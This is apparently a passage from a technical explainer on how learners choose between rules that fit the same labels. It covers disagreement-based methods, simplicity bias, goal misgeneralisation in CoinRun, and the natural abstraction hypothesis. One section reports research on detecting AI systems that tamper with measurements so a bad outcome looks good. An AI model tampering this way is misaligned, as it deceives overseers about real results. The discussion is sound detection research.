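The engineers first choose a lower bound on the mix rate. With 1,000 unlabelled photographs and a bound of 10%, they assume that at least 100 are cross-type, by default 50 of each kind. For every photograph, ACE calculates the probability of each kind of disagreement. If head A gives *happy* a probability of 0.7 and head B gives it 0.4, the probability that A answers *happy* and B answers *sad* is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, while the probability of the reverse is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. ACE selects the 50 photographs with the highest probability of each kind, trains the heads as if those opposing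 answers were labels, and then selects again. This training makes small initial differences between the heads grow, but doesn't train them to disagree on the other 900 photographs. In practice, the researchers select within small batches and raise the bound gradually from zero.

If the bound is no higher than the true share of each kind of cross-type example, a perfect pair of heads has a loss of zero, the lowest possible. Daniels and colleagues prove that the DivDis loss has this property only at the mix rate where the features are independent, and the D-BAT loss only at 100%. For Waterbirds the features are independent at a mix rate of 50%, which is the rate in the dataset's unlabelled images, so DivDis got its 82.4% under conditions that suited it. However, the property only ensures that no wrong pair has a lower loss than a correct one. As Daniels and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary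 training on the labels has it too, since two caption heads and a correct pair both fit the labels perfectly.

They compared the methods on six fully correlated datasets of images and text, with mix rates from 10% to 100%. At a mix rate of 10%, ACE with a bound of 10% outperformed every other method, but its accuracy declined as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 50%, ACE outperformed the others at mix rates of 50% and above and did badly below that. DivDis and D-BAT had their own best results at 50% and 100%, as in the study by Benoit and colleagues. The researchers used the correct answers to match each head with a concept, so these scores measure how well the methods find candidates, and a user would still have to choose a head.

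When the researchers kept the exceptions in Waterbirds, ACE with a bound of 50% and DivDis were about equally accurate on birds overall (92.8% and 91.0%). ACE was much better at finding the other candidate, with 90.7% accuracy on backgrounds against 72.9% for DivDis.

The engineers need some idea of the mix rate to set the bound. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several bounds and taking the highest one that doesn't cause a large increase in the loss on held-out data. This worked very well on artificial datasets and moderately well on realistic ones, but they chose the cut-off for "large" using the true mix rates and test results, which a user would not have. They also acknowledge that heads that fit the labels can learn to disagree about something irrelevant. Aligned AI partly funded the work, and the paper describes the algorithm as patent pending.

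ACE is built on the premise that labels are insufficient, but part of its justification comes from the other side of the debate. Training on firm answers tends to move the boundary between *happy* and *sad* away from clusters of similar examples and into the sparse regions between them. Daniels and colleagues expect this to help because they assume, based on the natural abstraction hypothesis, that the boundaries of human concepts also lie in sparse regions. If the boundary of an intended concept ran through the middle of a cluster, ACE would probably miss it, and people could not then recover it by choosing among ACE's heads. ACE therefore still depends partly on the world's structure to find good candidates.

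### When disagreement is not enough

If the unlabelled photographs contain only the two original combinations of face and caption, the two rules agree on every photograph the learner has, and asking a person to label any of them won't help choose between the rules. Benoit and colleagues found that both DivDis and D-BAT fall to chance accuracy as the mix rate approaches zero. Someone could make a cross-type photograph by printing "SAD" over a smiling face, but only if they already knew that the face and the caption were separate features.

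A similar limit applies to methods that learn from several *environments*, which are labelled datasets collected under different conditions. These methods look for features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if the misleading feature varies in the same way in every environment, it can be impossible to identify the features worth keeping, even with unlimited data. The result implies that a few very different environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

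Even with plenty of cross-type examples, making classifiers disagree doesn't guarantee a good one. There are 16 ways to label four ambiguous photographs, and one can pick seven of them so that any two differ on at least half of the photographs but each gets at most two right. Benoit and colleagues prove more generally that for n unlabelled examples there can be 2n − 1 classifiers that disagree this much, none better than guessing. Since researchers usually train only two heads, they have to rely on the network's prior to steer those heads towards sensible rules.

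Experiments by Benoit and colleagues suggest that this dependence on the prior is large. They ran DivDis and D-BAT with various network designs and kinds of pretraining, and assumed that someone would always choose the best head. Using the second-best network instead of the best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. No network was best on both datasets, and the one with the highest accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, did poorly throughout. Going from two candidates to five didn't close the gap. With one network, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds stayed at 57.1% with anywhere from two to five candidates.

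The best network can also depend on which unlabelled images are available. Benoit and colleagues built a two-class task from ordinary photographs in which two shortcuts were fully correlated with the right answer. A simple fully connected network tended to learn one shortcut, and ResNet18, a network designed for images, tended to learn the other. They then trained D-BAT on the same labelled data with two different sets of unlabelled images.

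| Unlabelled images on which the right answer always contradicts | Fully connected network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The fully connected network's shortcut | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's shortcut | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT worked well when the unlabelled images contradicted the shortcut the network had learned, but otherwise performed close to chance. The outcome therefore depends partly on what networks tend to learn first, often the simplest feature, even when people will make the final choice.

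### How many answers the choice takes

Suppose a learner has found N equally likely candidates, and a person correctly answers its yes-or-no questions. Identifying the right candidate takes log₂ N bits of information, and each answer provides at most one bit. Choosing between two candidates takes one answer, and choosing among four takes two. For 200 candidates, log₂ 200 is about 7.6, so the learner needs eight answers in the worst case, even with the best questions.

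For the double-digit images, two human labels can decide among four candidate rules: the top digit, the bottom digit, "zero only if both are zero" and "zero if either is". If a person labels a zero above a one as *zero*, only the top-digit rule and the "either" rule remain. Their label for a one above a zero then decides between those two.

Eight answers are enough to choose among 200 candidates only if each question splits the remaining candidates roughly in half. If every available image separates just one candidate from all the others, the choice could take 199 answers.

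Mistakes increase the number of answers needed. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, eight answers are all correct only 66% of the time. Asking three people each question and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to about 0.7% per question, if their mistakes are independent. The 24 answers then identify the right candidate about 94% of the time. By information theory, an answer carries at most 0.71 bits at a 5% error rate and 0.28 bits at a 20% error rate. Picking one of 200 candidates with near certainty therefore takes at least about 11 answers at the lower error rate and 28 at the higher.

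Lee and colleagues give a formula for people who label images at random. To select the best of N heads with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to label

m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

images, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an error rate measured on m random images is likely to be from the true one. If every head's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error, the best head comes out on top. The chance that at least one of the N measurements is further off than that is at most 2N exp(−mΔ²/2), and setting this equal to δ gives the formula.

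For the face and caption rules at a mix rate of 10%, the difference Δ is 0.1. If the labels contain no mistakes, the ways of choosing images compare as follows.

| How people choose the photographs to label | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Pick one on which the two rules disagree | 1 |
| Pick at random, for a 95% chance of including a cross-type photograph | 29 |
| Pick at random, using the general formula with δ = 0.05 | 877 |

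The formula gives far more labels than this case needs, because it also covers heads that make mistakes of their own. The number grows slowly with the number of candidates, and for 200 heads it is 1,798, about twice as many as for two. In most of their experiments with two heads, Lee and colleagues used labels for the 16 images that the heads disagreed about most.

*Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows how training one classifier and asking people about the images on which it is least certain can fail. A classifier that has learned to go by the background will be confident that a water bird standing on land is a land bird, so a search for uncertain images can miss the exceptions it most needs. The paper's method uses *metadata*, such as the region each picture comes from. It averages the classifier's uncertainty over all the images from one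 source and requests labels from the sources with the highest averages. The paper reports better worst-group accuracy than standard methods in a setting where the correlation is strong but not full. In the terms used earlier, metadata is further data, which here helps decide which images people should label.

Counts of this kind can also omit labels that engineers used earlier to tune a method. Lee and colleagues point out that several older methods were tuned on labelled data from the new setting, and argue that held-out data from the original setting is enough to tune DivDis. Daniels and colleagues doubt this when the data is fully correlated, because a head that has learned only the shortcut scores perfectly on it. They tune ACE with a loss that uses unlabelled images but no labels from the new setting.

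### Answers that are not labels

A person can supply the deciding bit without labelling a cross-type example. Lee and colleagues tested their visual check on the digit-and-vehicle images, using Grad-CAM to map the regions each head relied on. For a labelled image from the original training set, both heads gave the same answer, but one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's highlighted the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the labels were about vehicles could choose the right head from that one image.

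Lee and colleagues write that this uses "nothing beyond what was used during training". That is true of the images, but a person supplied the knowledge that the vehicle matters, which was not in the training data. The method also depends on the candidates using different parts of the image. It would work for telling apart a rule based on the face and one based on the caption, but it would be less useful for two rules that are both based on the mouth, such as "is smiling" and "is showing teeth".

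People can also answer that a difference doesn't matter. Developers often train language models on pairs of responses for which people have said which they prefer. If the preferred responses tend to be longer, the model may learn to favour length. If people judge a long response and a short one equally good, that *tie* is evidence that length has no value in itself. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes a way to pick the most useful ties from a larger pool. When the misleading correlation was reversed at test time, models trained with selected ties were more accurate than models trained with a larger number of randomly chosen ties. The experiments used fully or partly controlled settings, and the method assumes that a pool of reliable ties already exists.

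General knowledge of a situation can sometimes replace answers about individual cases. Daniels and colleagues applied ACE to *measurement tampering detection*, the task of recognising when measurements indicate a good outcome that did not happen. On trusted examples the measurements are always accurate, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements indicate a good outcome" are fully correlated. On untrusted examples, an AI system may have interfered with the measurements.

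The researchers assume that the system never tampers when the outcome really is good. The two concepts can then differ only when the measurements indicate success but the outcome is bad. ACE trains the heads to disagree only in that direction, so the head that outputs "bad" when they disagree is the one tracking the outcome. The same method would work on the captioned faces if their owner knew that people sometimes printed "HAPPY" over an unsmiling face but never "SAD" over a smiling one. Every photograph on which the heads disagreed would then show an unsmiling face, and the head that output *sad* would be the face head.

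On two benchmarks, ACE did better than simple baselines without using any labels from the untrusted examples. A method that looks for inconsistencies between several measurements did better still, although on one benchmark it led by no more than one percentage point. ACE doesn't need such inconsistencies, so it might be useful against a system skilled enough to leave none. But it still relies on the assumption about when tampering happens. If the measurements could also indicate failure after a good outcome, the direction of a disagreement would no longer show which head to trust.

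## What networks trained from scratch choose

A network trained on the captioned faces will give an answer for any photograph, including a smiling face captioned "SAD". If its owners collect no unlabelled photographs and ask no one, the network's prior determines that answer, so it matters in practice whether the prior tends to favour what the owners want. Networks trained from scratch are a good place to start because they begin with random weights and learn only from the task's own examples. Any preference they have between rules that fit the labels equally well therefore comes from their design and training procedure.

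### Simplicity bias

When several rules fit the labels, ordinary training tends to find a simple one. Researchers have often used this tendency, called *simplicity bias*, to explain why networks do well on new examples from the same source. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. If every positive example lies above zero on some scale and every negative one below, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the scale, it needs four.

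Shah and colleagues also created MNIST-CIFAR, the dataset that Lee and colleagues later used to test DivDis. Each image joins a digit from MNIST with a vehicle from CIFAR, and the two are fully correlated in the 50,000 training images. To find out which half a network relied on, Shah and colleagues randomly swapped one half of each image with the same half of other images, so that half no longer carried any information about the class.

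Four image networks with different designs classified the ordinary images with 100% accuracy. Randomising the digits shuffled their outputs between the two classes, while randomising the vehicles had essentially no effect. The networks could have learned to recognise the vehicles, since one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

This suggests that the networks that scored no better than 50% in Lee and colleagues' tests were classifying by the digits rather than guessing. The same networks would have scored close to 100% if the task had been to classify digits. Shah and colleagues also found that networks stay confident when the complex features contradict the simple one, so a network's confidence may not show which feature it is using.

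The bias persisted when the simple feature was a worse choice. In one artificial dataset, one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted every label, and the networks relied only on the simple one. In another, the simple feature could predict 95% of the labels and each complex one could predict all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and got about 5% of new examples wrong, while networks trained without that feature made no mistakes. Their accuracy on the training examples was above 98%, so they had apparently memorised many of the examples that the simple feature got wrong, without learning the rule behind them. An ideal reasoner would have switched to a complex feature after seeing a few of those examples. Simplicity bias can therefore cause mistakes even when the training labels contain enough information to make the right choice.

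Later work has qualified these 2020 experiments. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) repeated the digit-and-vehicle test on small networks and found that longer training did not help. It also found some evidence that a network "forgets" its initial random features once the simple ones are enough to classify the training set. But DivDis did recover the vehicle rule, so the failure comes from ordinary training on those labels and is not inevitable for networks.

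### How predictive a feature is and how easily a network extracts it

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the training labels, from its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Fully correlated features all have the same predictivity, so the network's choice among them has to depend on availability. In the terms used earlier, labels provide evidence about predictivity, and availability is part of the prior.

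To vary the two properties separately, Hermann and colleagues generated data from two hidden quantities, a core feature z_c and a shortcut z_s. They combined these into a single input:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, and α_s and α_c set the strength of each feature. Raising α_s makes the shortcut easier to extract without making it more predictive. *Nesting* also changes availability, by passing a feature through layers of random nonlinear transformations that make it harder to recover. The researchers defined *shortcut bias*, on a scale from −1 to 1, as how much more a network relies on the shortcut than a statistically optimal classifier does.

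When the core feature and the shortcut each predicted 90% of the labels, the networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the difference in availability was large enough, they relied more on the shortcut even if it was less predictive, as with one that predicted 85% of the labels and was 64 times as strong as the core feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and comparatively weak in linear ones.

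Hermann and colleagues also derived the direction of the bias mathematically, for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If the network is linear, availability has no effect. If it uses ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, the direction depends on the sign of

(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂)

where a₁ and a₂ are the availabilities of the two features and μ₁ and μ₂ increase with their predictivity. A positive sign means that the network is more sensitive to the more available feature. This is always the case when the features are equally predictive and differ in availability. For features that predict 85% and 90% of the labels, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28, so the less predictive one has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as available. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the sign gives only the direction of the bias. It doesn't show how many mistakes a real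 network will make.

In images, availability depends partly on size. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. The network relied more on the larger shape, sometimes even when that shape was less predictive. In the Waterbirds dataset, they fixed the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on these images.

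The implications of availability are less clear for the captioned faces. A face may cover more of the photograph than the word does, which would favour the face rule. But two printed words are probably easier to tell apart than two expressions, which would favour the caption rule. Aligned AI's suggestion that a network might use the caption is plausible, but these experiments don't establish it.

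Measuring availability in advance is also difficult. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that, on its measure, a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the right answer increased, so availability and correlation are hard to separate in practice. The measure can also miss a shortcut that a network learns later than another. In Waterbirds, most of the birds are land birds, and this imbalance acted as a shortcut in addition to the background.

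### Texture and shape

According to Hermann and colleagues, Geirhos and others found in 2018 that image networks trained on ImageNet classified objects mainly by texture, whereas people classify solid objects by shape. This is the best-known evidence that networks and people favour different features. Texture gives the right answer for many photographs, but a network that relies on it might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of the cat's wrinkled skin. Texture and shape usually occur together, so to find out which a network is using, researchers need cross-type images, which have the shape of one class and the texture of another.

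Later experiments suggest that the preference depends partly on how the test images present each feature. Hermann and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Tartaglini and colleagues in which the texture covered the whole image, including the background. As the researchers made the background fainter, the networks classified by shape more often. Some of the apparent preference for texture may have been a preference for whatever covered most of the picture. Geirhos and colleagues had also reported in 2018 that increasing a network's shape bias improved its accuracy and robustness. The original finding is best read as a description of particular networks and test images, since it doesn't show that every image network must favour texture.

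### Running right instead of seeking the coin

CoinRun, a simple video game, provides a similar test for goals. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents handle new levels. The character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. Because the coin is always there, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" are fully correlated.

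In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Further experiments supported the explanation that the agents had learned to move right, rather than to head for the wall at the end of the level.

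An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so the success rate is misleading. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a retest in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava better, and notes that the agent kept moving to the right after passing the coin. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison, using an invisible coin as the baseline. Their agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than that baseline implied, so they may not have ignored it completely.

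The agents became much better at pursuing the coin when Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

But exceptions don't always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a reward, a piece of cheese, in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Networks trained on Shah and colleagues' second artificial dataset also kept using the simple feature despite many exceptions.

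In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 trials, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Langosco and colleagues describe this as misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines. Someone who wanted it to collect yellow things would have been satisfied.

An agent can also come to value something that was merely useful during training. In another game, agents earned a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned them nothing. The two goals were not fully correlated in training, but collecting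 keys had been a reliable way to get the reward.

### Whether a better simplicity prior would be enough

A feature that a network can extract easily may not be part of the simplest rule, so a more principled preference for simplicity might favour the intended extension. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined this possibility in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, for a learner that tries to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour.

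Armstrong and Mindermann describe the person's wishes with a *reward function* R, which gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a *policy* π, a rule for what the person does in every situation. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume that the learner already knows π perfectly, along with how the environment works, so watching the person for longer can't teach it anything. It has to find the right pair (p, R) among those for which p(R) = π.

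Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner could produce the same policy whatever reward function it received. Without assumptions about how people plan, their behaviour therefore can't rule out anything they might want. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result that a learner with this uncertainty, whatever it does, has a *regret* of at least half the maximum under some possible reward function. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable outcome.

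Theorists usually avoid results of this kind by giving simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They show that several absurd pairs are very simple. The table applies these pairs to someone who plays chess badly.

| Planner | Reward function | As an account of a bad chess player |
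|---|---|---|
| Human-like, with human biases | What the person seems to want | Wants to win but plays badly |
| Produces π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing and makes these moves anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | Wants to make exactly these moves |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π takes, 0 for others | Wants to avoid these moves but always acts against their own wishes |
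| The human-like planner, reversed | The human-like reward, reversed | Wants to lose but plans as if trying to win |

Specifying the three middle pairs takes little more than a description of π and a few extra instructions. No compatible pair can be much simpler, because applying the planner to the reward function already gives π. The last pair differs from the first by a double reversal, so the two have similar complexity. A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't reliably favour wanting to win over wanting to lose.

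The proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, one in which a short program can express operations such as reversing a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result fails in some languages, such as one that encodes the human-like pair as a single 0. But someone could choose a language for that reason only if they already knew the right answer.

Pairs of "similar complexity" can also differ greatly in prior probability. If each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's prior probability, a difference of 10 bits makes one pair about 1,000 times as probable as another. The theorem allows small differences in complexity, but gives no reason to expect them to favour the human-like pair.

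Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the human-like pair is much more complex than the simplest pairs. They argue that describing human biases precisely would take a lot of information, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple way to infer wishes from behaviour. If the conjecture were false, the human-like pair would be about as simple as the absurd ones, so simplicity would still not single it out.

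The paper considers several ways around the result:

- **Penalising slow programs.** This doesn't exclude a planner that ignores its reward function, since it runs about as fast as the policy itself.
- **Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex.** This excludes the three middle pairs, but one could use the second pair in some situations and the third in others. Reversing the human-like pair also leaves the balance between its two parts much as it was.
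- **Treating human biases as the best use of a limited brain in ancestral conditions.** Armstrong and Mindermann say that this seems extremely difficult in practice and wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.
- **Looking inside the person's head.** They imagine a poker player, Alice, who may want to win money or to flatter her opponent by letting him win. The same move could serve either aim, but the steps that led to it would differ. A learner that could follow those steps might tell the aims apart, if it knew what the symbols in her head stood for.

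The last proposal uses further data rather than a better measure of simplicity.

People do manage to infer one another's wishes, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Someone who thinks the intended extension is usually recoverable can accept all of this. The theorem shows that a general preference for simplicity isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out a suitable prior from another source, such as the learner's design or pretraining.

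The theorem also shows that human answers depend on an assumption about labellers. The same labels could come from someone who wanted smiling faces labelled *sad* but always wrote the opposite of what they meant. The earlier calculation of the odds ruled this out by assuming that labellers are right 95% of the time. The labels don't establish that assumption, though few people would object to it.

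### Tests in which the wrong answer is easier

The experiments on digits and vehicles, on CoinRun, and on artificial data are good evidence that a network's prior can favour an unintended extension, but not of how often it does, because researchers designed most of them to produce that result. They would have had little reason to build a benchmark from cases in which the easier feature was also the intended one. Shah and colleagues paired a simple feature with a complex one, and only conjecture that their conclusions hold more widely. Langosco and colleagues set out to demonstrate goal misgeneralisation, not to estimate its frequency across tasks.

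Researchers have relied on artificial tasks partly because "feature" has no precise general meaning. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, give this reason for the use of partly synthetic images in earlier demonstrations. The two features are easy to identify when someone has joined an image of a digit to one of a vehicle, but features in an ordinary photograph are much harder to identify.

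Less is known about features that are equally easy to learn. Lee and colleagues trained several networks separately on an artificial task with three input features, and each network relied on a roughly equal mix of all three. Daniels and colleagues expect the boundary an ordinary network learns to cut through the cross-type examples, unless the network has a strong bias towards one concept. Such a network would not consistently follow either the face rule or the caption rule. Its answer for a mismatched photograph might depend on how broad the smile was and how clearly the word was printed.

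The networks were also small, and most learned from a single narrow task. Results for ResNet18 or a game-playing agent may not hold for large models already trained on varied text and images. The benchmark's pairing of digits with vehicles was arbitrary. Cars have no connection with zeros elsewhere, so even a learner with broad knowledge of the world would have had little basis for deciding which half of the picture mattered.

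## Whether the world's structure singles out the intended concept

Most concepts that people teach by example are less arbitrary than a pairing of cars with zeros. A learner can study the structure of trees, faces and temperatures without any labels. If different learners tend to divide up the world in the same way, a learner may already have the intended concept when it sees the first label, and then it only has to match the labels to that concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that this will often happen.

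### What the hypothesis claims

John Wentworth, the alignment researcher who developed the hypothesis, divided it into three claims in 2021:

1. *The world admits compact summaries.* A gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but predicting its effect on the rest of a gearbox takes only one number, its angle of rotation.
2. *Many kinds of learner find the same summaries.* People and neural networks that had to predict gearboxes would all come to represent the angle.
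3. *Everyday human concepts are among these summaries.*

The main argument for the first two claims is that most details have no predictable effect on anything far away. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving. The effects of each hair's movement are soon lost in noise, so tracking the cat's individual hairs wouldn't help the mouse or almost any other animal, whatever its goals.

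Extending a concept also requires natural abstractions to be discrete. A gear has a rotation speed ω and a temperature T, and one could define a continuous range of mixtures of the form ω^α × T^β. If all of these were equally natural, a few examples could never show which one a teacher meant. Wentworth thinks natural abstractions are roughly discrete, and his evidence is that people learn words from very few examples. Someone who has never seen snow and has no concept of it will recognise it as a distinct kind of thing soon after arriving somewhere snowy.

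Different cultures use different concepts, which looks like evidence against the hypothesis. Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI safety, gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track their progress between two islands by imagining how a third island moves relative to the stars. Some anthropologists mistook this third island for an emergency refuge, although it sometimes didn't exist. Sotala concluded that concepts depend on people's tasks and tools. Wentworth replied that people's values affect which abstractions they use, but not which are available.

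In this reply, Wentworth defends a fairly modest version of the hypothesis. John Maxwell, commenting on Wentworth's plans, had distinguished the claim that each subject has one natural set of concepts from the claim that it has a manageable number of useful ones. Wentworth's reply fits the second claim, with people's purposes determining which of the available concepts they use.

### When two learners must share a concept

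Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one learner can be certain that another learner's model contains its concept. A *latent variable* is something a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Suppose that two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. A latent Λ is *natural* over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

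- **Mediation.** For someone who knows Λ, X₁ provides no further information about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

The printed captions are a simple example. Let X₁ be the first letter of the caption (H or S) and X₂ the last letter (Y or D). Either letter reveals the word, and given the word, neither letter adds any information about the other. The word is therefore a natural latent over the two letters. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in a container. Any reasonably large portion of the gas gives almost the same reading, and given the temperature, the details of one portion reveal almost nothing about a distant one.

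Under their main theorem, if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob could use that satisfies mediation. Mediation requires everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common to pass through Bob's latent, and redundancy makes Alice's latent part of what they have in common. Conversely, Alice can be certain of a translation only if her latent is natural. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's latent must be recoverable from each of them separately, which is the redundancy condition. If both learners use natural latents, each latent determines the other.

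The theorem also tolerates small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell illustrate with a coin. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority result satisfies redundancy approximately, because the two batches nearly always agree. Someone who has seen only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first.

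Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half. These make up 6% of the possible coins, and their majority result is about equally likely to be heads or tails, so the uncertainty is roughly 0.06 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines Carol's majority result to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A learner that describes coins by their bias can therefore interpret one that describes them only as "mostly heads" or "mostly tails". The reverse doesn't hold, since "mostly heads" is compatible with a bias of 0.6 or 0.9.

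Natural latents don't always exist, and the captioned faces show why this matters. Let X₁ be the part of the photograph showing the face and X₂ the part showing the caption. Assume that the two expressions are equally common, that the two kinds of mismatch are equally common, and that the other details of the face and caption are unrelated.

| Mix rate | Uncertainty about the expression after reading the caption | Natural latent over face and caption |
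|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | One, which is both the expression and the word |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | None that is exact |
| 50% | 1 bit | Only a constant, which carries no information |

When the expression and the word are fully correlated, each determines the other, so the theorem treats them as one latent. Alice could think of that latent as the expression and Bob could think of it as the word. Their translation would then be correct for every training photograph but wrong for every mismatched one. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how probable each observation is. Its guarantee doesn't cover mismatched photographs if they have probability zero. The learner has to see faces and words apart from each other somewhere before natural latents can separate them.

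### Gaps in the theory

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, three AI safety researchers, published a detailed critique of Wentworth's work in 2023. They thought many of the hypothesis's claims had substantial evidence behind them, but that little of it came from his theorems.

One of their objections is that the theory measures information but not how difficult it is to extract. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If f is such a function and no two inputs give the same output, then f(X) contains all the information in X, but nobody can in practice recover X from it. Two learners could therefore have the "same" abstraction in forms that neither could recognise. Wentworth agreed completely and said he had spent the previous month mainly on this problem. The 2025 theorem still has this limitation, because it shows that a translation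 exists but not that anyone could compute it.

The critics also objected that the results depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. Each particle's position then reveals which side the other is on, so the side is redundant information. Physicists might equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and in that description the redundancy can vanish. Wentworth answered that the physical world strongly favours dividing things by location, because causes act locally. The critics were unconvinced, since describing many particles by their centre of mass also seems reasonable. *Natural Latents* assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to divide their observations, so it doesn't settle this dispute.

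The theory has improved on other points. Some of the early theorems applied only at infinite distances, where even a gear's rotation has no effect. Wentworth accepted this criticism, and the 2025 theorems apply to finite systems and give explicit error bounds. But they cover only latents that meet certain conditions, and they don't establish how many human concepts meet those conditions or how reliably neural networks learn the ones that do. Chan, Lang and Jenner were worried that the project had produced no major experiments in about two years, although its original aim was to test an empirical claim. Wentworth said he had run fairly simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits.

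### Whether separately trained networks agree

Other researchers have tested the second claim more directly by comparing networks that learned from different kinds of data. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. It suggests that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

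The usual test compares the models' *representations*, the lists of numbers a network computes internally for each input. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) uses 1,024 images with captions. It lists the ten images most similar to each image in the vision model's representations, and the ten captions most similar to its caption in the language model's. The score is the average overlap between the two lists, where an image matches its own caption. If three of the ten match, the overlap is 30%, compared with about 1% by chance (10 of the 1,023 other pairs).

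Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models can get higher scores without agreeing more. The first affects *global* measures, which compare the overall arrangement of all the inputs. Even when two representations are unrelated, random coincidences produce some apparent correlation between them. If they have d₁ and d₂ independent dimensions of variance 1, the expected sum of the squared covariances over n samples is

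d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

With 1,000 dimensions in each representation and 1,024 samples, this is about 978 instead of zero. Common global measures adjust for the size of each representation, but they still include a false score roughly proportional to the number of dimensions.

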